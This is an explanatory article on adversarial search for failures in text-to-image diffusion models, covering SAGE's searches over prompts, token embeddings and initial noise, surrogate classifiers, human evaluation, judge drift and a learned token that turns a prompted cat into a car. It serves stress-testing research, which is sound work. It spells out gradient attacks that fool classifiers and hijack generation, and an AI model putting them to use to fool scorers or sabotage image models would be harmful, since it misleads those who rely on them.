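# Adversarial search for failures in text-to-image diffusion models

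## What is being searched, and what counts as a failure?

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written prompt and a sample of random noise. It removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 all work roughly this way. On simple prompts the picture usually matches the words, but sometimes it leaves out the one thing the prompt names, puts a colour on the wrong object, or comes out mangled.

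Adversarial search uses a program to look for these failures. The program changes an input to the model, scores the resulting picture and uses the score to choose the next change, until a picture fails or the search reaches its limit. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, the best-known system of this kind, which searches the wording of prompts, the vectors that represent the words and the starting noise.

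### From "A photo of a cat" to a picture

When a user types a prompt such as "A photo of a cat", software first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A network called the text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). The part of the model that draws the image receives the prompt only as these vectors.

Two encoders, CLIP and T5, come up often. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. The two were trained together on captioned pictures, 400 million for the early versions, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors; Conwell and Ullman (2022) give a short account in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. T5 is a language model trained only on text. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses CLIP and DeepFloyd uses a large T5, while *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder to Stable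 Diffusion. The encoder may be pretrained and stay frozen while the image generator trains, or the two may train together, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. A frozen encoder was never trained to produce vectors that are good for generating images, which is a reason to consider the encoder and generator separately when looking for the source of a failure.

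The other input is the initial noise, an array of thousands of numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The software draws a new array for every picture, and most users never see it. An integer called the seed determines the array. *InfSplign* (2025), a study of object placement, uses seed 42 for every prompt in a benchmark so that generation always starts from the same noise.

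How does a network learn to turn noise into a cat? Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe. Training takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise, and training lowers the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. An influential early model took 1,000 steps. A later sampling method, DDIM, skips many of them, which reduces quality somewhat.

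Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, laid the basis for Stable Diffusion. They ran the process on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels in a single pass at the end, and they let the text in through a layer known as cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

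$Q$ comes from the half-denoised picture, $K$ and $V$ from the text vectors, and $d$ is a scaling constant. At each location the layer compares $Q$ with the $K$ of every token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' $V$ in those proportions. *A-STAR* (2023) shows maps of these weights in which the weights for the token "cat" are high where the cat appears. The layer runs at every denoising step, so a bad text vector harms the picture each time.

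All of this can be written as $I = G(p, z)$, where $I$ is the picture, $G$ the model, $p$ the prompt and $z$ the initial noise. Strictly, this holds only if the sampler adds no randomness of its own. The original 1,000-step sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, but DDIM in its usual form does not, so the same prompt and initial noise give the same picture.

### Three places to intervene

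A search can change the words in the prompt, and anyone with access to a text box can type the failing prompts it finds. Searching over words is difficult because they are discrete. Nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "car", so the search can't take small steps.

A search can also change the token embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens. Users can't edit these directly through a text box, but a tester who runs the model on their own machine can replace an embedding with any vector, including one that matches no word. Embeddings can be changed in small steps, which makes the search much easier, but the result may be an input that no user could write.

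A user can control the initial noise only by picking a seed, if the service allows it, and can't know beforehand what a given seed will do. A tester with access to the model can set the noise array directly, but should look for failures only in arrays that could plausibly have come up by chance. An array of identical numbers might well produce garbage, but we would learn little from it because no random-number generator would ever draw such an array.

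A tester's options therefore depend on their access to the model. In white-box search, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would affect the score. In black-box search, the tester sees only the pictures. DALL-E 2 was a black box to outsiders, who could send it prompts and look at the results, whereas Rombach and colleagues published the weights of their models.

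### What "adversarial" means for a generator

The term "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers. Millière (2022) explains in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that an adversarial example in that field is a photograph with a small, carefully computed change to its pixels that leads the classifier into a gross error, while a person still sees the same thing. The change has to be small because after a large one, the classifier's new answer might be correct.

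For a generator, the input has to be ordinary rather than nearly unchanged, and the search succeeds when such an input produces a wrong image. "A photo of a cat tracking bears" is more than a tiny edit of "A photo of a cat", but any English reader can picture it, and Liu and colleagues found that 96% of the images generated from it lacked the cat.

Checking for failures is also harder with a generator. Someone who attacks a classifier knows the right label in advance, but with a generator, a person or another program has to determine whether each new picture is a failure. That program is usually an image classifier, which has adversarial examples of its own.

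### Kinds of failure

The clearest failure is a missing key object, such as when the prompt names a cat and the image contains none. Because this failure is also the easiest to detect automatically, SAGE begins its prompts with "A photo of a" followed by the name of an object.

In other pictures everything is present but in the wrong relation or with the wrong attribute. Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *T2I-CompBench*, sort these errors into colours, shapes and textures on the wrong object, and into spatial and non-spatial relations, with examples from Stable Diffusion 2. An attribute can also spread from one object to another. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "A fish and a gold ingot" and got a golden fish in all 12 pictures. When they removed the word "gold", they got none in 12, which is evidence that DALL-E 2 doesn't draw fish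 gold by default.

A picture can also show the right subject distorted, such as a cat with a shape no real cat has, or it can look natural but be unrelated to the prompt. Liu and colleagues found both failures when they searched the noise. The categories overlap, since an unrelated picture also lacks the key object. A program that checks only for a cat will count a missing cat and an unrelated picture as the same failure, and it will pass a picture with the cat on the wrong side of the dog.

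Counting missing objects separately from wrong relations changes how the results should be interpreted. In *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) gave several models prompts such as "A donut above an airplane" and used an object detector to locate both objects.

| Model | Both objects present | Relation correct, given both | Correct overall |
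|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 63.9% | 59.3% | 37.9% |
| Stable Diffusion (first version tested) | 29.9% | 63.0% | 18.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8% | 63.2% | 30.3% |

On spatial prompts, the first Stable Diffusion places objects slightly better than DALL-E 2 when it draws both of them. Its score in the last column is half of DALL-E 2's because it draws both objects less often. Neither model places objects well, because the test compares the centres of the two objects along one axis, so random placement would be right about half the time.

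Newer models can mostly draw the object when a prompt names only one, but they still get relations between objects wrong. *SpatialReward* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Image scores 0.99 out of 1 on prompts with one object and averages 0.23 on a new test of harder spatial instructions.

### One bad picture against a bad prompt

The noise changes from picture to picture, so a prompt has a failure rate, and each picture is one random draw. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, a set of twenty pictures has a 64% chance of including at least one failure, and a search program that keeps the worst picture it generates will almost always find one. Finding one failure shows only that the rate is above zero.

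To check whether a failure is just bad luck with the noise, researchers can hold the prompt fixed and draw new noise. Liu and colleagues generate 100 images for each prompt or embedding their search finds and report the share that fail, the failure generation rate. When 96 in 100 fail, bad luck can't explain the failures, so the cause must have something to do with the wording.

Gokhale and colleagues made only four pictures per prompt, but they used 25,280 prompts, and their results are good evidence that some prompts fail much more often than others. DALL-E 2 got at least one of the four pictures right for 73.6% of prompts and all four right for 7.5%. Its overall success rate was 37.9%, so if every prompt had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 85% and 2%. The difference indicates that successes and failures cluster by prompt, which is why a search over prompts is worth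 running.

A failure that comes from the noise needs a different check. With a deterministic sampler, rerunning the same prompt on the same noise array reproduces the same picture, so the tester has to try nearby arrays or keep the array and change the prompt.

### Probing by hand

Before there were search programs, people wrote difficult prompts and looked at the results. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and within weeks *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reported results for fourteen prompts, with ten pictures for each. One prompt asked for a red ball on a blue pyramid, behind a car, above a toaster. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but no prompt produced ten.

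Conwell and Ullman were more systematic. They combined 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under", "touching" and "helping", with random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, which gave them 75 short prompts and 1,350 pictures. They asked 169 people which pictures matched the prompts, and on average people accepted 22%. The variation within a single relation is more informative than the average. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspect that DALL-E 2's training data included many pictures of children with bowls and that the model had not learned a general concept of touching. That is plausible, though they could not inspect the training data.

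Gokhale and colleagues' study hardly counts as a search by hand, since they generated their prompts from a template and scored the pictures with a detector. Its scale exposed a weakness in the smaller studies. Marcus and colleagues had concluded from fourteen prompts that DALL-E 2 almost always shows all the objects when a caption names only two or three. Over Gokhale and colleagues' 25,280 prompts, the detector found both objects in 64% of pictures. Some of that gap may be detector error, and many of the template's pairs are odd (a microwave and an elephant, for example), but fourteen prompts were too few to settle the question.

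Other work in 2022 studied the opposite case, nonsense prompts that produce coherent pictures. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) noticed that DALL-E 2 writes gibberish when a picture calls for text, and they used that gibberish as prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another string produced bugs in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. They took this as a sign of a hidden vocabulary and guessed that the strings were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. Millière was doubtful, and explained the bird result by noting that the phrase shares its opening tokens with *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. He also showed that such words can be built deliberately. "Uccoisegeljaros", which he assembled from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, also produces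 birds. These are real oddities of the text encoder, but they are weak examples of failure because nobody who types gibberish has a correct picture in mind.

Hand probing had limits that more effort would not have removed. People test what they already suspect. Marcus and colleagues say they designed their prompts around conjectured weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues complain that the field consequently kept finding the same fault, trouble combining several objects. Few people would have suspected the verb "tracking", for example. Rassin and colleagues, who built their prompts and controls one at a time, wrote that a larger study would need to generate prompts automatically, which they called challenging.

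A fixed list of prompts also exposes fewer failures as models improve. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DALL-E 3 on Conwell and Ullman's prompts, a third of them slightly reworded. Agreement for "on", "in" and "near" rose from under 40% to over 80%. They had to write new prompts, such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger", to find the remaining failures.

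No one can choose the thousands of Gaussian numbers in the initial noise by hand to produce a particular failure. By 2023, the parts of an automatic method were available. Stable Diffusion's public weights let researchers compute gradients, language models such as Meta's LLaMA could propose the next word of a natural sentence, and image classifiers could score the pictures without human review.

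## How can a program tell that an image has failed, and how do people check it?

One search can generate hundreds of pictures, and each needs a score before the next step, so people can't do the scoring. SAGE instead uses image classifiers as a surrogate, an automatic scorer that replaces human judgement during the search. If the prompt names a cat, the program looks for inputs that lower the classifiers' probability for "cat".

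That probability can fall because the generator stops drawing the cat, which is the failure the tester hopes to find, or because the classifiers don't recognise a cat that is drawn correctly. The second case is a false failure, an image that the surrogate rejects although a person finds it correct. Following the gradient can lead to either kind of image. Liu and colleagues observed that the images with the worst scores were mostly classifier errors.

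### The same optimisation, aimed at the classifier

Researchers who test classifiers want exactly these pictures. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, used Stable Diffusion to make natural adversarial examples, realistic pictures that a person reads correctly and a classifier misreads. They started from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat", kept the initial noise fixed and changed only the token embedding of "cat":

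$$\min_{\hat e}\; L\big(F(G(\hat e, z)),\, y\big) + \lambda R(\hat e, e)$$

Here $e$ is the original embedding, $\hat e$ the altered one, $z$ the noise, $G$ the generator, $F$ the classifier and $y$ a wrong label. The loss $L$ falls as the classifier's prediction gets closer to $y$. $R$ measures how far the embedding has moved, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized, which helps keep the picture a cat. If any wrong label is acceptable, the program can just lower the score for "cat", as SAGE does.

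Lin and colleagues chose ten ImageNet categories, including broccoli, hamster and forklift, that the classifier ResNet-50 recognized well and people could judge easily. For each category they prepared 20 noise samples that produced pictures the classifier labeled correctly, for a total of 200 runs of 20 small steps each. In 43.5% of the runs, the classifier mislabeled at least one picture in which a person still saw the right object. The rate was 10% when they changed the initial noise instead, and 20% when they changed the text encoder's output.

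For someone testing the generator, these successes are false failures, because the search hardly damaged the pictures. In the broccoli runs, 24 of 400 images (6%) no longer looked like normal broccoli, while 8 of 100 (8%) looked odd before any optimisation. A tester who trusted ResNet-50 would have wrongly reported dozens of generator failures.

Pushing harder to fool the classifier eventually harms the image. *VENOM* (2025), a later method for making such pictures, describes a trade-off in earlier diffusion-based attacks between fooling the classifier and preserving image quality. A search for generator failures can therefore return both pictures that the classifier misreads and pictures that are broken, and the score alone won't distinguish them.

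Using a more robust classifier helps, but even these can be fooled. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen et al., 2023) reports that its diffusion-generated images fooled the most robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers hardened against attack, almost 100% of the time.

### SAGE's classifiers

SAGE's prompts all begin with "A photo of a" and an object name, so the surrogate only has to detect whether that object is present. Liu and colleagues used 20 common objects, such as a cat, a train and a chair. They accepted every related category in ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, so "tabby" and "tiger cat" both counted as cats.

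They then combine several models that make different mistakes:

- a Vision Transformer (ViT), a standard type of image classifier;
- a detector from Detectron2, a software library for locating objects;
- DAT, then the best method on ImageNet-C, a test that uses corrupted photographs;
- a second ViT, which they trained on Canny edge maps, line drawings that an algorithm extracts from photographs.

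If $P_i(I)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the key object in image $I$, the surrogate is the sum

$$S(I) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} P_i(I)$$

and the search lowers $S$. The paper's main text and appendix use opposite signs for this score, but only a search that lowers the summed probability looks for missing objects. With four models that each give the cat a probability of 0.9, $S$ is 3.6. Fooling one of them completely still leaves 2.7, so the search has to go on until the others also lose the cat. When the search looks for natural pictures that have nothing to do with the prompt, SAGE adds a classifier that separates distorted images from natural ones.

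Liu and colleagues found that large changes of style and adversarial noise still fooled the rest of the ensemble, a weakness that the edge classifier addresses. A cat with strange fur or colours can confuse a model that relies on texture, but its outline stays the same. A classifier that uses only outlines is harder to fool without changing the animal's shape, which a person is also more likely to notice.

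They ran the search on Stable Diffusion 2.1 40 times with the edge classifier and 40 times without it, and had people check the results. Adding the classifier raised the number of true failures from 13 of 40 (32.5%) to 31 of 40 (77.5%), leaving nine false failures. The 95% intervals are roughly 20% to 48% and 62% to 88%, so 40 runs each are enough to show a real improvement. The improvement may not be due to outlines, however, since adding any further model would also have made the ensemble harder to fool. A fairer comparison would have added another photograph classifier instead of removing the edge classifier altogether.

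### The human check

Seven students aged 22 to 28, from three institutions, checked the images. Three of them, picked at random, scored each image from 1 (nothing related to the prompt) to 5 (a precise depiction). Liu and colleagues counted an image as correct if its average score was at least 3. The evaluators also judged whether the prompts that SAGE found were natural and intelligible, because no image can be correct for a prompt that no one understands.

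The paper reports how much the three scores varied for each image. The examples in the last column are worked out from the definition of variance.

| Variance of the three scores | Share of images | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.222 | 76.2% | 4, 4, 3 |
| 0.222 to 1 | 23.4% | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 or more | 0.4% | 1, 2, 4 |

A variance of 0.222 means that two people agreed and the third was one point away. Scores three points apart would give a variance above 1, so in 99.6% of the images no two evaluators differed by more than two points. That is good agreement, but a single point can decide whether an image passes. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 pass, while 3, 3 and 2 fail with an average of 2.67, yet they are both in the top row of the table. A figure for how often the evaluators agreed on pass or fail would have been more useful.

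Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the evaluators saw all of the generated images or a sample. For prompts, the team ran 512 searches per model and generated 100 images for each result. Three scores for every image would come to 153,600 scores for a single model, or about 22,000 per evaluator.

### Search success and failure rates

Liu and colleagues report the failure generation rate (FGR) of each prompt or embedding and a search success rate (SSR), the share of search runs that find a failure within a fixed number of steps. An (A) after either rate means that the classifiers identified the failures, and an (H) means that people did.

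Computing the SSR requires a threshold for how often an input must fail before it counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues count a token embedding as a failure if its FGR is above 80%, and a prompt if its FGR is above 10%. A search over the initial noise needs no such threshold because it returns a single noise sample, which counts as a failure if its image fails.

The threshold for prompts is only 10% because the surrogate classifiers miss many failures. A prompt can specify an action, a viewpoint or a number, but the classifiers check only for the key object. Liu and colleagues noticed that when several images lacked the object, many of the others had also missed the main idea of the prompt, so they treat a few missing objects as a sign of a wider problem. Even this threshold would have missed the prompt about a cat drawing a flower. The model tended to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower,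 and in one set of images the classifiers marked 6% as failures, while people marked 95%.

The 10% mark appears to apply to the human counts too, although this reason no longer holds there. This matters less because the prompts that passed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average FGR(H) of 67.5%, far above the mark. However, that average excludes unsuccessful searches, so it isn't the failure rate of a typical SAGE prompt.

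Across 512 runs for each type of input, the classifiers and the people gave these success rates for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Input searched | SSR(A) | SSR(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| Token embeddings | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Prompts | 55.3% | 59.8% |

For noise and embeddings, the classifiers count too many successes, as expected when the search works directly against them. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard gradient attack from classifier research on the noise. The classifiers counted 64.3% of its runs as successes and people counted 12.5%, so only about one apparent success in five was real. For prompts, the classifiers count too few successes, because people notice wrong actions and relations that the classifiers can't detect. The 87.5% and the 59.8% can't be compared directly, since an embedding has to fail eight times as often as a prompt to count as a success.

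A hundred pictures give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If 10 of them fail, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With 400 pictures and the same share of failures, it narrows to about 7% to 13%. High rates are easier to establish. If 96 of 100 pictures fail, the interval runs from about 90% to 99%.

With 100 pictures, even a rare failure will usually turn up at least once. If a prompt fails 3% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent pictures is

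$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

A method that counted a prompt as a successful find if any of its pictures failed would therefore report almost every such prompt. Even 100 correct pictures don't rule out a 3% failure rate, because a prompt with that rate produces 100 correct pictures about one time in twenty.

Chance alone can't explain SAGE's prompt results. If all 512 prompts had a true failure rate of 5%, only about six would show more than 10 failures in 100, but people counted 306 that did. A larger concern is how often the plain template fails. On GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, the simplest prompts for five especially fragile objects, including an umbrella and a basketball, produced unrelated images 50.5% of the time, so they would pass the 10% threshold before a search added any words. The problem is much smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the rate was 2.7%,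 but a search's success rate should still be reported with the failure rate of the unchanged prompt.

Random noise also affects benchmark scores that average over many prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 on FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt roughly halves these figures. A one-point difference between two models may therefore be due to chance.

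### Vision-language models as judges

Newer scorers can check more than whether an object is present. A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so it can check whether a cat is drawing or a ball is red. TIFA uses a language model to split the prompt into small questions, while VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one question. CLIP similarity takes less compute, and ATM, a gradient-based prompt search from 2023, uses CLIP to check images, but CLIP handles fine distinctions of meaning poorly.

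*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares several such judges with human ratings. Its preferred method, Soft-TIFA, asks about each object, attribute and relation separately and then combines the answers. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, Soft-TIFA reaches an AUROC of 94.5%, which is how often it scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. VQAScore reaches 92.4% with the same model, and TIFA 91.6%.

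That is good enough for ranking ordinary images. But a search selects images with bad scores, so it collects images the judge wrongly scored as bad along with the generator's real failures.

Vision-language models make many mistakes. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the questioner, to write questions that another would answer incorrectly. The questioner is given a photograph and rewarded for each valid question about it that the other model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, gave wrong answers to 32.2% of the valid questions from an untrained questioner. This rose to 47.6% after the reward-based training, and to 50.7% when the questioner was first trained on questions from existing tests.

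The questions grew harder during training. Early ones asked about whole objects, while a later one asked for the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Judging generated images usually involves simpler questions, so these failure rates don't carry over directly. But Qwen3-VL-8B, the model behind the 94.5% result, still answered 39.0% of a larger questioner's questions incorrectly. Reading signs, logos and labels stayed hard for all the models tested.

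Jain and colleagues also used a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and checked it against people. People agreed with it on 80% of decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of decisions about whether an answer was wrong, which Jain and colleagues describe as strong agreement. That agreement is enough to support the finding that training the questioner helps, since the gain is large, but the exact failure rates are uncertain because people disagreed with a quarter of the judge's decisions about answers.

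Some researchers now use a second judge model. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scores images on one benchmark with both Qwen3-VL-8B and a larger model from another family, InternVL3.5-38B. In an adversarial search, a judge that wasn't used in the search is a sensible first filter, because it may correctly score images that the search's own judge gets wrong. It can't replace people entirely, since both models may make the same mistakes.

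### Benchmarks that drift away from people

A judge that worked well on one generation of image models may work badly on the next. Kamath and colleagues studied this with GenEval, a popular benchmark of 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. GenEval checks images with an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and uses CLIP to identify colours. When it came out in 2023, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images.

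Kamath and colleagues had three people judge every image from eight models, including extra sets for six models that can work from longer, rewritten prompts. They collected 23,226 judgements. These are some of the results without rewriting:

| Model | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
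| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval rejects 24.6% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and people reject 6.9%. Even if GenEval caught every real failure, at least seven in ten of the images a tester found by using it to search for failures would be good.

Kamath and colleagues blame a change in the images. In COCO photographs, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. In their example, Bagel generates a table that looks different, and the detector misses it. The position test compares the boxes around two objects and limits how much they may overlap, so it would probably also reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table.

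A simpler explanation for part of the growing gap is that the models improved, which would widen it even if the detector handled new images as well as old ones. Suppose GenEval still misjudges 17% of images, as it did at its release, and errs at the same rate on correct and incorrect ones. If people accept a share $h$ of a model's images, the human score will exceed the GenEval score by $0.17(2h - 1)$. This predicts a GenEval score 2.6 points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the measured figure is 2.4, and about 15 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where it is 17.7. As a model improves, there are more correct images for GenEval to reject by mistake and fewer bad ones for it to pass.

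A constant error rate can't explain everything, though, because it would leave the models in the right order. GenEval ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image below both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rank it first. The judge must therefore make more mistakes on some models' images than on others', which supports Kamath and colleagues' account.

The problem also appears in newer work. *EPIC* (2026), a method for improving images during generation, produced 227 outputs that GenEval marked as failures, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (83.7%). The exact share could be off because a model did this check, not people, but the result agrees with the human study.

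GenEval 2, the replacement, has 800 harder prompts, and people judged only 35.8% of the images from the best of the eight models to be fully right. Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to drift less because it uses simple questions, but they don't promise that it won't. Writing new prompts doesn't solve this either. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) continually generates new prompts so that models can't overfit to a fixed list, but notes that its results still depend on the automatic evaluator.

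### Comparing two images instead of judging one

A program can also look for failures without a correct picture for reference. *MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from software testing. A tester can check whether a program that computes sines gives the same result for $x$ and $\pi - x$ without knowing the right value. MetaLogic similarly generates pictures from equivalent prompts, such as "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", and compares them.

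MetaLogic compares pictures made from pairs of prompts that mean the same thing under rules of logic. For example, the second prompt may change the order or grouping of objects or add a double negative. Florence-2, a vision model, lists the objects in each picture and draws a box around each one. If the lists or the numbers of objects differ, MetaLogic reports a misalignment. For prompts about position, it also compares the positions of the boxes' centres. Shen and colleagues ran 800 pairs and found misalignments in 59% for Flux.dev, an open-weight model, and 71% for DALL-E 3. They inspected random samples of the flagged pairs by hand and judged about 90% of them genuine.

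The method doesn't show which of the two pictures is wrong, and it misses a failure that occurs in both. It also works only if the prompts allow a single correct answer. Shen and colleagues saw this problem with "a cat or a dog", which either animal satisfies, and rewrote those prompts so that both alternatives name the same objects. Some of their other prompts still have the problem. "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog" is true of a picture with a cat, a dog or both, so two correct pictures can differ. The printed template for counts pairs one cat and two dogs with two cats and one dog, which don't mean the same thing. This may be an error in the table, since an example in the text is correct.

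The prompts' awkward wording is a further complication. Shen and colleagues report a misalignment rate of 65.3% in one passage and 75% in another for prompts built around "or", compared with about 46% for those built around "and". They partly attribute the difference to complicated grammar, and many of these prompts would be hard for a human reader to follow too.

The clearest evidence comes from the simplest prompts, plain "and" prompts with no positions, for which 21% of Flux.dev's pairs disagreed. This doesn't show that the wording caused the difference, because Shen and colleagues don't say that they used the same initial noise for both pictures. If a model draws each picture correctly 89% of the time regardless of wording, and its errors are independent, about 21% of pairs will include at least one wrong picture. Running the same prompt twice with different noise would show how much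 disagreement arises by chance. Only a higher rate for reworded prompts would be evidence of a weakness in the model's understanding of language.

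## Can one added token embedding override the rest of the prompt?

SAGE's simplest search adds one vector to the prompt and adjusts it until image generation fails. Because a vector can change in small steps, the search can follow a gradient directly. Text vectors also enter the image generator at every denoising step, so the search can use even a gradient computed near the end of the process to adjust the added vector.

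Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the SAGE paper, set out the procedure. The prompt is "A photo of a cat [x]", where [x] is an extra slot with its own vector $\tau$. That vector starts at zero, and the initial noise stays the same for the whole run. At each iteration the program computes $S$, the classifiers' summed probability for "cat", and updates the vector:

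$$\tau \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-2.5,\,2.5]}\big(\tau - r\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\tau S)\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_\tau S$, so all the numbers with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.001, and $r$ is a random value between 0 and 1, which Liu and colleagues found helps the search escape dead ends. If one number in the vector is 0.1, its gradient is positive and $r$ is 0.6, the number becomes $0.1 - 0.001 \times 0.6 = 0.0994$.

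Clipping keeps every number between -2.5 and 2.5, but it has no effect at these settings because a run lasts at most 250 iterations, so no number can end up more than 0.25 from zero. The program takes the gradient from step 5, counting back from the finished picture, instead of tracing it back through the whole denoising process.

### How often it works

A search counts as a success if more than 80% of 100 pictures with fresh noise fail. These are the results when people judge the pictures:

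| Model | Search success rate, SSR(H) | Failure generation rate, FGR(H) | CLIP similarity to original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 0.698 |
| DeepFloyd | 84.2% | 82.5% | 0.610 |
| GLIDE | 88.0% | 94.7% | 0.677 |

The success rates are very close, and with 512 runs per model, each has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so DeepFloyd's lower rate could be due to chance. The average failure rates cover only successful searches, and the 80% threshold pushes them up.

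Random sampling of the vector on Stable Diffusion 2.1 found no failures that met the threshold. If the true success rate of random sampling were above about 0.6%, 512 runs would probably have produced at least one. This control shows that the search has to find a particular kind of vector, because adding an arbitrary one to the prompt doesn't make the cat disappear.

It is less surprising that such vectors exist, because Stable Diffusion 2.1's text vectors have 1,024 numbers each and the search can adjust all of them using the image generator's gradients. Liu and colleagues also don't require the embedding of [x] to stay near that of any word, whereas Lin and colleagues penalized changes that moved the embedding of "cat" too far.

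### Turning a cat into a car

The search described so far accepts any picture without a cat. Liu and colleagues also run a targeted version that tries to replace the cat with a chosen object, such as a car. Instead of just lowering $S$, the program raises

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{q}\big(1-2P_i(I)\big) - \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathrm{CE}\big(C_i(I),y\big) + \lambda_2\cos\big(I,T(y)\big)$$

The first sum uses the classifiers' probabilities for "cat", so each classifier contributes 1 if its probability is 0 and -1 if its probability is 1. In the second sum, $C_i(I)$ is the classifier's prediction, $y$ is the target and CE is cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability for "car". The last term is the CLIP similarity between the picture and $T(y)$, the prompt "A photo of a car". Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 2.

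With four models, the first sum can only range from -4 to 4. If each model gives "car" a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy terms add up to about 18.4, so early in the run, making the picture more like a car improves the objective most. At 50%, they add up to only 2.8, so removing what remains of the cat matters more.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes Stable Diffusion always draw a car when they append it to "A photo of a cat". Appending the ordinary word "car" usually gives a picture with both a cat and a car. The learned vector removes the cat because the objective penalizes any cat that stays in the picture.

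Cross-attention may explain how one vector can override the rest of the prompt, though Liu and colleagues don't test a mechanism. The weights on all the tokens add up to one at each location, so a high score for one token leaves less weight for the others. In a prompt of ten tokens, if [x] scores 5 and the others score 0, [x] gets 94% of the weight at that location. A vector that scores highly everywhere could leave little weight for the rest of the prompt, and its contribution could then make the picture a car.

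### What the similarity score misses

The extended prompt, "A photo of a cat [x]", has a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to the original prompt and 0.546 to "A photo of a car". By this measure it is still closer in meaning to the cat prompt, but the model generates a picture of a car. Liu and colleagues conclude that the added vector barely changes how the language model encodes the prompt, and that the representation of language is fragile.

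The similarity is a cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP normally condenses each text into a single vector for this comparison. The image generator in Stable Diffusion 2.1 receives a separate vector for every token and can give one of them most of the weight. A change to the prompt can therefore have a large effect on the image but little effect on the similarity between the condensed vectors. The similarity also doesn't measure what the model drew, because it is calculated only from the texts.

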